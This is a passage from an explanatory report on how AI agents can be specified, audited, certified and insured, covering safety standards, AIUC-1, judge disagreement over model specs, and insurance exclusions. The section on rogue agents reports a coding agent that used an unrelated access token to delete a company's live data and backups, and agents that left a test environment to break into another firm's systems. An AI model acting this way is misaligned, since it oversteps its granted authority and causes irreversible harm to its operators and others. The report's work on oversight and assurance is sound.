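If the vessel becomes dangerous at 220 °C and the temperature can rise by one degree a second, the safety system has 40 seconds to stop the rise. A tester can simulate each cause and check every cell in its row. The table does not cover how the ordinary controller chooses the temperature, so the controller could be a thermostat, an operator or a neural network.

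Suppose the ordinary controller lets the temperature run away once every ten years, and the company will tolerate one explosion every 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. That falls within SIL 2, which covers between one failure in 100 and one in 1,000.

This greatly shortens the clean record needed. By the 3/*n* rule, showing directly that explosions happen less than once in 5,000 years would take 15,000 years of operation without one. Showing that the controller loses control less than once in ten years takes 30 years of operation without a loss of control, which 30 similar reactors could accumulate in one year. Engineers can support the remaining factor of 500 by analysing and testing a few sensors, valves and lines of logic.

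The multiplication works only if the two systems fail independently, so engineers keep them apart, usually with different sensors and processors. If one controller fault in 20 also disabled the safety system, an explosion would occur about once in 200 years, even if the safety system never failed in any other way. Unless the controller itself meets IEC 61511, the standard also bars a company from assuming that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record.

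Separate equipment can still fail unnoticed. In 2005, at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck while a pipeline was filling it. An independent switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in position. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring 43 people.

Deliberate interference is another danger. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to reprogram them. A physical key on the controllers could have prevented this, but staff had left it in the position that allows programming. The attackers made a mistake, and the controllers shut the plant down. An AI agent with access to the plant's network would be another reason to keep the key in the position that blocks programming.

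In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They advise operators to keep a person responsible for important decisions and to make sure the plant can continue safely if the AI fails. They prefer sending data out of the plant to the AI over giving the AI permanent access to the plant's systems. They also say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. The guidance is not binding, but it is consistent with IEC 61508, which recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level (SIL) 2 and above.

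### Runtime assurance in aircraft

A reactor can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight needs something else to take over. The ASTM International standard F3269, first published in 2017 for drones and later extended to other aircraft, describes how to arrange this. A monitor tracks the aircraft while a complex function flies it. If the aircraft gets too close to a limit, a switch hands control to a simpler recovery function that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The monitor, switch and recovery function need strong evidence that they work correctly, while the complex function can have less.

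Consider a drone that must not cross the boundary of an airfield. If it flies at speed *v*, the switch takes time *t* to react and the recovery function can slow the drone at rate *a*, the distance it needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop, so it must switch modes when the boundary is 60 metres away. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 90 metres and would overshoot the boundary by 30 metres. The engineers have to specify the worst wind in which the drone may fly. They also need a rule for handing control back, or the drone could switch repeatedly between the two modes near the switching point.

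The US Air Force has used this design on the F-16 fighter since 2014, with the pilot as the complex decision-maker. A computer predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the ground. If the pilot hasn't acted by the last moment when a crash can still be avoided, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control. The system has saved several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness in hard turns. The task suits a monitor well because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and because pulling up is nearly always safe.

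The camera that detects other aircraft is a much worse candidate. To detect that the network has missed an aircraft, the monitor would need another way of finding it, such as radar. If that second detector were reliable enough to trust, the designers might not need the camera.

### Harms that pass under the limit

Even a danger that is easy to measure may have no safe fallback. On 14 August 2003, a protective relay in Ohio responded to a heavy load at low voltage as if it were a short circuit and, as it was set to do, disconnected a major power line. The load moved to other lines, many of which then disconnected too, and about 50 million people lost power. A later American reliability standard, PRC-023, requires grid companies to set such relays to tolerate heavy loads. One way to comply is to set a relay to tolerate 150 per cent of the load that the line can carry for about four hours.

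Finance has a milder version of this problem. Cancelling Knight's orders would have stopped its losses from growing but left it with billions of dollars of shares to sell. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. The renewal agent falls back on referring the patient to a clinician, which is safe if her tablets will last until the clinician replies. A specification could include that condition, for example by requiring the agent to start each request at least a week before the tablets run out.

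Market manipulation is harder to prevent with limits because an order may be harmful only because of its purpose. A trader who wants to buy cheaply can place a series of small offers to sell, wait for the price to fall, buy, and cancel the offers. Each order may be within every limit and legal by itself. American law defines this offence, "spoofing", by the intention to cancel, which a pre-trade control cannot measure. Counting cancellations is not enough, because honest traders also cancel most of their orders when prices move. RTS 6 leaves manipulation to separate surveillance software, which can raise an alert after the trader has bought the shares. The deadline for an alert is the start of the next trading day, or the end of that day if people are involved in the process.

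An AI adviser can also give unsuitable advice while taking only permitted actions. Suppose it moves a retired woman's savings into a volatile fund. The order is small and the price is fair, so no pre-trade control blocks it. Whether the advice was bad depends on her income, her debts and when she will need the money. The bank could cap risky funds at 20 per cent of savings for customers over 75, but that would also block good advice to a wealthy 80-year-old investing for her grandchildren. A more accurate rule would also have to use those other facts about the customer.

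A limit on actions can't stop a system from wrongly failing to act. If a bank's fraud agent freezes a man's wages by mistake and ignores his appeal, a control that checks payments won't catch the error, because the agent sends none. A monitor can catch the delay if the bank has specified a deadline for answering appeals, such as four hours, but the agent could still meet that deadline by rejecting every appeal.

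## What can an auditor attest to about an AI agent?

A bank's fraud agent could reject every appeal without breaking any payment limit, so the bank might learn of the problem only from an audit. An auditor could read a sample of the agent's decisions and report whether they were right. But she would need criteria to judge them against, and auditing standards restrict which criteria she may use.

### Suitable criteria

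Accountants carry out assurance engagements under an international standard called ISAE 3000, on which Australia's ASAE 3000 is based. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes it. IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* uses the word "criteria" for the benchmarks in an audit and requires them to have five characteristics. The renewal company's 10,000 approved transcripts do badly on most of them:

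| Characteristic | What it means | Do the transcripts have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help readers of the report make decisions | Partly. They help with patients like those in the record |
| Completeness | The results omit nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | No. They include nobody over 80 and no forbidden action |
| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results | No. Two auditors could infer different rules |
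| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | Doubtful. The company supplied the transcripts |
| Understandability | Readers can understand the results | Partly. Each transcript is clear, but "consistent with the other 9,999" is not |

IAASB also rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria, so a clinician's verdict that a renewal was "acceptable" is not enough unless somebody has written down what makes one acceptable.

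If an auditor finds before starting that the criteria are unsuitable, she must ask the client to improve them. If the client can't, she must turn the job down unless the law obliges her to take it, and in that case her report must not mention ISAE 3000. If she discovers the problem later, she must consider withdrawing. If she stays, she has to qualify her opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one.

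Transcripts are much more useful evidence. If the criterion is "the agent renews only drugs on the approved list", two auditors who check the same transcripts should get the same answer. But this criterion covers only which drugs the agent renews, and a hospital that read a favourable opinion might assume that the auditor had also checked doses and drug interactions. The IAASB allows an audit of one part of a larger subject, but the auditor should consider whether that part is what readers need to know about.

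The company could also ask for less than an opinion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) lists "agreed-upon procedures" among the jobs that do not count as assurance. In such a job, an accountant might count the chlorthalidone renewals with no blood test on file and report the number without judging it. A hospital with its own rule about blood tests might find that number more useful than a general opinion.

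### Auditing the company or certifying the product

Many companies that want a certificate for their AI turn to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for "AI management systems", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews that an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found such a system in place and that it met the standard, but it does not show how any particular agent behaves. The renewal company could assess its risks on schedule, record every meeting and still have an agent that renews tablets for patients who need a kidney test first, although a good management system makes it more likely that somebody will notice.

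Product certification examines the agent itself. ISO/IEC 17065 sets rules for the bodies that certify products, services and processes, including rules on their impartiality and competence. It does not set requirements for the product, so the certifier needs a separate document that does. Such documents have long existed for toasters, but somebody would have to write one for an agent that renews prescriptions. The certificate would cover only those requirements and the version the certifier examined. It would not show that the company could manage the next version competently.

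A reviewer can combine the two approaches. Darlington's regulator first satisfied itself about the people and the process, then inspected parts of the shutdown software.

*Context-specific certification of AI systems*, an article in *AI and Ethics*, presents a case study of a pilot programme in the financial industry in which a third party certifies a particular AI system. It proposes such certification as an interim measure until legislation catches up. The article addresses principles such as fairness, explainability and accountability, which a certifier would have to turn into more specific requirements before two assessors could reliably reach the same verdict. For a lending system, for example, "fair" might become a maximum difference in approval rates between applicants with the same income and debts.

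### AIUC-1, a standard for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched a private standard for AI agents in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes the July 2026 release of this standard, AIUC-1. It has 51 requirements in six groups. Some concern what the agent does, and others concern what the company writes down:

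| Group | Number | A requirement about behaviour | A requirement about documents or procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent leaks of personal data | Publish a policy on customers' data |
| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authority | Control the release of technical details |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent answers outside the agent's scope | Define the risks and grade their severity |
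| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls | None |
| Accountability | 15 | Tell users that they are dealing with an AI | Write a plan for security breaches |
| Society | 2 | Prevent help with cyberattacks | Documenting the safeguards is an accepted alternative |

Six requirements call for outside testing at least every three months. Testers try to manipulate the agent with hostile inputs. They also look for harmful answers, answers outside its scope, invented facts, unauthorised tool calls and other risks on the company's own list. Sensiba, an auditing firm, says an agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified, and that an auditor must review its production code, configuration and logs.

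None of the six requirements sets a maximum failure rate. The company also writes the list of risks that guides much of the testing, so two certified agents may have faced quite different tests. If the renewal company left "renews without a current blood test" off its list, a tester might never test for it.

For most other kinds of behaviour, the standard asks for safeguards. To restrict unsafe tool calls, for instance, a company should limit the agent to approved functions, check the details of each call, cap the number and value of transactions, and keep a log. AIUC labels these safeguards "should" and supplementary ones "may". Tamper-evident logs and human approval for sensitive tool calls are both "mays", but an auditor who bases an opinion on the logs has good reason to insist that they be tamper-evident.

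The accountability group consists mostly of plans, policies and records. An auditor can confirm that a plan for harmful outputs exists and names someone responsible, but this is weak evidence of how often harmful outputs occur. In the society group, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the company that built the agent may not have tested it for the dangers this group covers.

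AIUC gives a good example of how the evidence should fit together. The risk is that an agent makes an unauthorised refund, and the control objective is that it uses only approved tools, within set limits. The auditor examines the configuration that enforces the limits and the records of tool calls, while a tester tries to get a refund through. The report then lists the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and the remaining risk. The evidence can be traced from the hazard to the test, and a program could check much of it if the limits were numbers.

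AIUC also advises against treating an agent's written reasoning as authoritative evidence, because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. An auditor should rely on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions, human approvals and consequences. For the renewal agent, a log showing that it queried the pharmacy database is better evidence than its own statement that it did.

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* raises concerns about independence. The vendor chooses both the agent to be certified and the auditor. AIUC accredits the auditors, writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on the insurance if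 they certified bad agents.

The strength of that incentive depends on how much insurance AIUC sells and how much of the risk it keeps. Even with the incentive, AIUC has a more basic conflict of interest because, according to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, its team helps a company fix gaps and then tests the result. Schellman does not give such advice, so it is more independent than AIUC's testers.

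Updates are another difficulty. Audits are annual and AIUC repeats its technical tests quarterly, according to Zeltser, so an agent that changes monthly could go through two or three versions between tests. AIUC-1 requires companies to define which changes need formal approval, including a new model or a material change to the agent's instructions. For other changes, it suggests a 10 per cent change in test performance as a possible threshold. An agent whose success rate fell from 95 to 87 per cent would not reach that threshold, although its error rate would have more than doubled.

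### Prose policies and the judges who apply them

Some developers of language models publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source and explains its principles with examples. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies mainly on the model's judgement and sets only a few absolute prohibitions. As audit criteria, both have an advantage over transcripts because their principles can apply to new cases. But they may not meet the reliability requirement, because different people might apply the principles differently.

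Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where such documents give poor guidance. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve a company's IT costs. They selected a varied set of 300,000 from more than 410,000 requests.

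Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. On more than 220,000 requests, at least two models disagreed significantly, and on more than 70,000, most of the models disagreed substantially.

Google's models have no reason to follow OpenAI's rules, so these totals do not count flaws in any one document. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, using the majority verdict of three language models as judges. The judges called all five answers non-compliant or ambiguous for 1.1 per cent of randomly chosen requests, and for 5.1 per cent of requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed with one another.

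If every answer fails, the document may contradict itself, or OpenAI may have trained all five models badly. Zhang and colleagues read examples and found real contradictions. One principle tells models to assume that users have good intentions, while others restrict dangerous information, so for some requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, any response breaks a principle, whether the model answers or refuses. They also found places where the document was too loose. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. All of them passed, even though some suggested safer alternatives and others offered nothing.

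The disagreement between judges matters more to an auditor. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. A company's result would thus depend heavily on which judge its auditor used. Pairs of judges agreed on between 67.5 and 76.8 per cent of answers, or 72.2 per cent on average. If they had flagged answers at random at these rates, they would still have agreed about 52 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

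(0.722 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.520) = 0.42,

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The same figures imply that all three judges gave the same verdict on only about 58 per cent of answers.

In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm, and the model gave a simplified educational example instead. Claude passed the answer, but o3 failed it because it lacked a disclaimer that the model was not a licensed financial professional. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to different readings of the document rather than to mistakes, so more capable judges would not necessarily agree more often. A clearer rule about when an answer needs a disclaimer would probably help.

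The requests were deliberately difficult, and judges would probably agree more often about ordinary ones. An auditor could use a prose policy for cases where several judges give the same verdict, and report separately how often they disagree. She could not honestly give a single compliance rate for all cases without saying whose reading of the policy it reflected.

### Audits required by law

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

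The annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must examine whether the developer complied with the law and assess its internal controls for compliance. The law requires each developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that auditors must evaluate whether the developer follows its own framework and whether there are material gaps.

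Under ISAE 3000, auditors can normally presume that criteria in a law are suitable. This helps more with duties set out in the Illinois law, such as publishing a report before releasing a new model, than with promises that a developer writes for itself. An auditor could check a promise not to release a model that scores above a stated level on a particular test, but a promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" would be close to the vague expectations that IAASB rules out. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the subjects that a developer's framework must address, including cybersecurity, outside evaluations and the developer's internal use of its models, but the developer could still address them weakly.

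The European Union's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a high-risk system goes on the market. The provider does this assessment itself for most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. An independent body assesses AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Providers that follow official "harmonised" standards are presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover, but the European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing them. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. Partly because of the late standards, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

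Neither law grades how thorough an audit of a frontier developer was. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from time-limited audits to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These levels describe how much confidence an audit justifies, whereas aviation's depend on how much harm a failure could do. A regulator could link the two by requiring a higher assurance level for systems that could do more harm. More access would help an auditor detect hidden test results or altered logs, but she would still need a definition of "clinical complexity" to judge whether the renewal agent had referred the right patients.

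## What do insurers need in order to cover an AI agent?

An auditor may have to turn down a job if nobody has written suitable criteria, but insurers have no such rule. Many already cover AI agents by accident because their older policies neither mention nor exclude AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent" in this way, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The insurer has charged nothing extra for the risk, and the customer cannot be sure that the insurer will pay.

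### What makes a risk insurable

House fires are well suited to insurance. Anyone can tell whether a house has burned, and past fires show how often they happen and how much they cost. Most fires damage only one or two of the houses an insurer covers, and owners have their own reasons to prevent them. Insurers can still cover a risk without these features, but usually at a higher price or with more exclusions.

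AI agents are harder to insure than houses. A failing agent may keep producing plausible results, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by AIUC, which sells insurance for agents. Even an obvious failure can be hard to classify. A wrong prescription could be a professional mistake, a product fault or the result of a security breach, and a company often has a separate policy for each. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, warns that cover may depend on how the injured party words the claim.

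Insurers also have little data on how often agents cause losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that no specialist AI insurer had published its claims history, and some had been selling cover for less than two years. Trout and colleagues compared public reports of AI incidents with AI use from 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled while use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, but see signs that the worst losses are growing, from an invented airline refund in 2022 to recent lawsuits over deaths.

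Past claims soon become a poor guide to future losses, because agents keep taking on longer tasks. Trout and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers run each agent through realistic tests and use the scores when setting the premium. A specification would help because testers could count each breach of it as a failure. But insurers would still need a claims history, because the specification would not show how many failures lead to claims or how much a court would award.

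The most serious difficulty is that many agents depend on the same few models. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million claim. The expected cost is

1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million a year.

If the claims are independent, they will total more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the businesses use one model, and the only danger is a faulty update that would harm them all. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but it comes as one $1 billion loss about once a century. If the insurer has to keep $1 billion available and pay investors 5 per cent a year for it, the capital alone costs $50 million a year, five times the expected claims.

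A specification might help investigators show that the model was at fault, but it would not stop the claims from arriving together. Leung and colleagues found no product that publicly offers to cover losses accumulated across many customers in this way. They suggest that businesses keep a second model supplier ready, which is already possible. Catastrophe bonds, which pass extreme losses to investors, would first need an agreed measure of when an AI failure had occurred. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. But the arithmetic does not depend on AIUC's figures, and Aon, which sells no AI model insurance of its own, has raised the same concern.

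Finally, insurance can make people careless. Once the renewal company is insured, it might save money by having physicians review 1 per cent of renewals instead of 10. Companies with dangerous agents are also the most eager to buy insurance. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, suggests that insurers require audits, certificates or limits on use. These conditions work best when they are specific, because an insurer can check whether physicians reviewed 10 per cent of renewals much more easily than whether the company "maintained appropriate oversight".

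### Exclusions and specialist policies

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which belongs to the data company Verisk and is unrelated to the ISO that writes international standards. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from an insurance agents' association, describes them:

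| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it removes from cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the forms define as a trained system that can create content or responses. An agent built on a language model almost certainly fits. But general liability policies usually exclude professional services, so the malpractice policy is the greater concern for the renewal company. A National Law Review article on healthcare quotes a professional liability exclusion used by the insurer Hamilton Select, which removes coverage for any claim "in any way involving" the customer's use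 of generative AI.

W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion is broader still. It applies to policies for directors, professionals and people who manage others' money, and excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. This breadth could backfire, because courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, and policyholders could argue that a definition that might include predictive text is ambiguous.

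It is unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, but describes the rollout so far as limited. A filing permits an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. AIG, for example, told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its own, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Customers may also resist, as Marsh, the largest insurance broker, says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

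Specialist insurers sell some of the missing cover:

| Insurer | What it covers | Limits and refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | Up to $50 million |
| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, such as invented facts and data leaks | Up to $50 million, linked to an AIUC-1 audit |
| Armilla | Errors by models and failures of agents | Up to $25 million; avoids medical diagnostics and mental health |
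| Testudo | Injury, financial loss, defamation and other harm from generative AI | At launch, refused companies that sell or customise AI models |
| Cowbell | Agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, among other failures | For small and medium-sized American businesses, from January 2027 |

Newsmax reported Armilla's refusals, and National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* described Cowbell's plans. The company whose agent renews prescriptions customises another firm's model, so Testudo's launch rules would have excluded it, though a pharmacy that used the agent might have qualified. To get cover from Armilla, the company would have to argue that renewing a prescription is not diagnosis.

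The limits on specialist policies are small compared with the liabilities of the largest AI developers, and the limits on extensions to ordinary policies can be even smaller. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a cyber policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. The available cover also doesn't match the recorded harms. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, none of which involved drift away from a model's training data. Seven products advertise cover for such drift, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent danger.

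### Valid credentials and rogue agents

In April 2026 an AI coding agent was working on a test system at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. When its credentials failed, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live data and backups with a single command, according to VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that the company recovered what it could from a separate three-month-old copy.

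Cyber policies usually assume that an outsider has broken in. Infosecurity Magazine argues that a loss like this may not qualify, because the agent was the company's own and the token was valid. It does not report whether PocketOS made a claim. An insurer could say that the token authorised the deletion, and a customer could reply that nobody had authorised the agent to use the token. Both readings are reasonable, because a token may technically allow far more than the company has approved.

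A written rule such as "The agent must not delete live data without approval from a named employee" could settle a dispute over a claim. Cowbell's planned policy covers agents that act without required approval, so a customer with this rule would have a strong claim if its agent broke it. A customer that had never decided which actions need approval would have a weaker claim for the same deletion.

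In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program. A company in Hugging Face's position may therefore have cover that one in PocketOS's position lacks.

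A company whose agents do the damage is in a weaker position. Its cyber policy will not automatically cover attacks on others, and its professional liability policy will generally require a wrongful act by the company, such as a failure to take reasonable steps to contain the agents. The insurer might also point to an exclusion for deliberate acts. Stewarts argue that an agent's conduct should not count as its operator's intention, because intent is a human state of mind, but courts have not settled this. Written limits on what the agents could do would be useful evidence that the operator did not intend the attack, but would not show that it had done enough to prevent it.

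The payout also depends on how many "events" the insurer counts. Suppose 1,000 actions by agents cause $20,000 of damage each, or $20 million in total, and the policy pays up to $5 million per event after the customer has paid the first $100,000 of each event's losses. The insurer pays $5 million if the actions count as one event, but nothing if they count as 1,000 events, because each loss is then below $100,000. A contract could avoid a dispute over the count by stating, for example, that all actions resulting from one instruction form a single event.

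### Cover based on measured performance

Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Leung and colleagues explain that the seller of an AI system guarantees its customers a level of performance, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. Some errors are normal, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance believes no technical method can fully prevent them. The loss occurs when performance falls below the guaranteed level.

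Suppose the renewal company promises a pharmacy chain that physicians will disagree with no more than 2 per cent of renewals in a random monthly sample of 1,000. If they disagree with 21 or more, the company owes the chain $50,000, which the company's insurer pays. The payout doesn't depend on proving negligence, but the contract must specify who reviews the sample and what counts as disagreement.

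It should also allow for chance variation in the sample. If the agent's true disagreement rate is 1.5 per cent, the sample's rate will still exceed the 2 per cent threshold in about 8 per cent of months. With a sample of 10,000, that would almost never happen, but the reviews would cost ten times as much.

This kind of cover suits a business that wants compensation for poor service. It does little for an injured patient, because a month with only one bad renewal would be well within the guarantee even if that renewal killed someone.

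### Rules 1 to 5, or "unreasonable"?

To cover injuries to patients, the renewal company needs a liability policy. Suppose it has five rules for every renewal:

1. The drug is on the approved list.
2. The supply is for 30, 60 or 90 days.
3. The dose matches the patient's last prescription.
4. If the drug is chlorthalidone, the patient has a blood test from the past 12 months with results inside stated limits.
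5. If the drug is a blood thinner, the patient has not reported bleeding.

One insurer offers to pay the damages the company owes for injuries caused by "any renewal that breaks rules 1 to 5", and another offers to pay those for injuries caused by "any unreasonable renewal".

The agent renews chlorthalidone for a man whose last blood test was 14 months ago, and he collapses because his sodium is too low. Under the first policy, the date of the test shows that the renewal broke rule 4. The parties may still argue about whether a newer test would have prevented the collapse and how much the company owes. Under the second policy, they could also argue for months about whether it was unreasonable to renew the drug when the test was two months out of date.

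The first policy is also easier to price. Say a program checks 100,000 past renewals and finds 20 that broke a rule. If one breach in 20 leads to a claim, the insurer can expect one claim per 100,000 renewals, which would cost $2 per renewal at the earlier average of $200,000 a claim.

For the second policy, physicians would have to judge the renewals. If one physician judged 20 unreasonable and another judged 100 unreasonable, the expected cost would be $2 by the first count and $10 by the second, assuming the same share led to claims. The insurer would probably charge for the higher figure.

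But the clearer policy can also leave the company without cover. Suppose the agent renews blood-pressure tablets for an 84-year-old woman who left hospital yesterday after low blood pressure made her fall. She falls again and breaks her hip. The renewal followed all five rules, so only the second policy would cover it. Bloomberg Law quotes Anthropic's warning that agents may act in ways "technically consistent with their instructions but contrary to the user's actual intent". An insurer could combine the two wordings, with a high limit for renewals that break a rule and a lower one for other unreasonable renewals.

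The company should also check what happens when a rule is broken, because an insurer can treat a breach as a reason either to pay a claim or to refuse it. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. If an insurer similarly made compliance with rules 1 to 5 a condition of cover, it could refuse the man's claim because the blood test was late.

### Doctors have no formal specification

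Insurers have long covered doctors and lawyers without a formal specification of their work. If a patient sues, a court decides whether the doctor took reasonable care. Doctronic's malpractice insurance already holds its software to a physician's standard, so a machine-checkable specification is not essential for cover. A long claims history may not be essential either. Trout and colleagues say that by the 1970s insurers had priced the risks of nuclear power with remarkable accuracy, using very little data.

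Unlike an AI agent, a doctor has a licence and years of training, and insurers have decades of claims against similar doctors. A doctor's mistake also usually affects one patient, whereas National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that an AI system may repeat a mistake "across an entire customer base". A developer can also change the judgement of every copy of an agent with one update. According to Newsmax, one property company tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

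Written standards have also helped insurers cover human professionals. After premiums for American anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, their professional society worked with insurers to study past claims and recommend safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted the practices got discounts of 15 to 25 per cent. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many people attribute the decline largely to such efforts. The standards did not describe everything a good anaesthetist does, and AI insurers could likewise begin with precise rules for the known dangers and rely on "reasonable care" for the rest.

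### Liability under European law

A new liability law can make the same agent more expensive to insure. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove the manufacturer's negligence, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

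The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. A company like PocketOS could not use it to recover the cost of losing business data. Manufacturers cannot contract out of this liability, so a cap like the one in Doctronic's terms of service would not protect them.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court presumes a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. But a company cannot escape liability just by showing that its product followed the company's own rules. If the 84-year-old woman lived in the EU, the renewal company might owe her damages even though its agent had followed all five rules. An insurance policy that covered only broken rules would leave the company to pay those damages itself.

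## How much of an AI agent's permitted behaviour can a machine check?

The insurer's five rules for the renewal agent are almost precise enough for a program to check. Rewriting them in logic removes the remaining vagueness and exposes a gap in rule 5. That rule bars the agent from renewing a blood thinner if the patient has reported bleeding, but an agent that never asks about bleeding will rarely hear of any, so it would nearly always comply with the rule.

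### The rules in logic

A checker treats a run as a list of tool calls in the order they happened. Each entry records which tool the agent called, the values it supplied and the result. Suppose the renewal agent has four tools, which let it read a patient's history, ask her a question, renew a prescription or refer her to a clinician.

Each tool has a contract. The precondition must hold before the tool runs, and the postcondition must hold for its result. The renewal tool takes a drug, a dose and a number of days, and its contract could be:

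Precondition: *drug* ∈ *L*, and *days* ∈ {30, 60, 90}, and *dose* = the last prescribed dose, and (*drug* = chlorthalidone → the last blood test is at most 365 days old and within limits).

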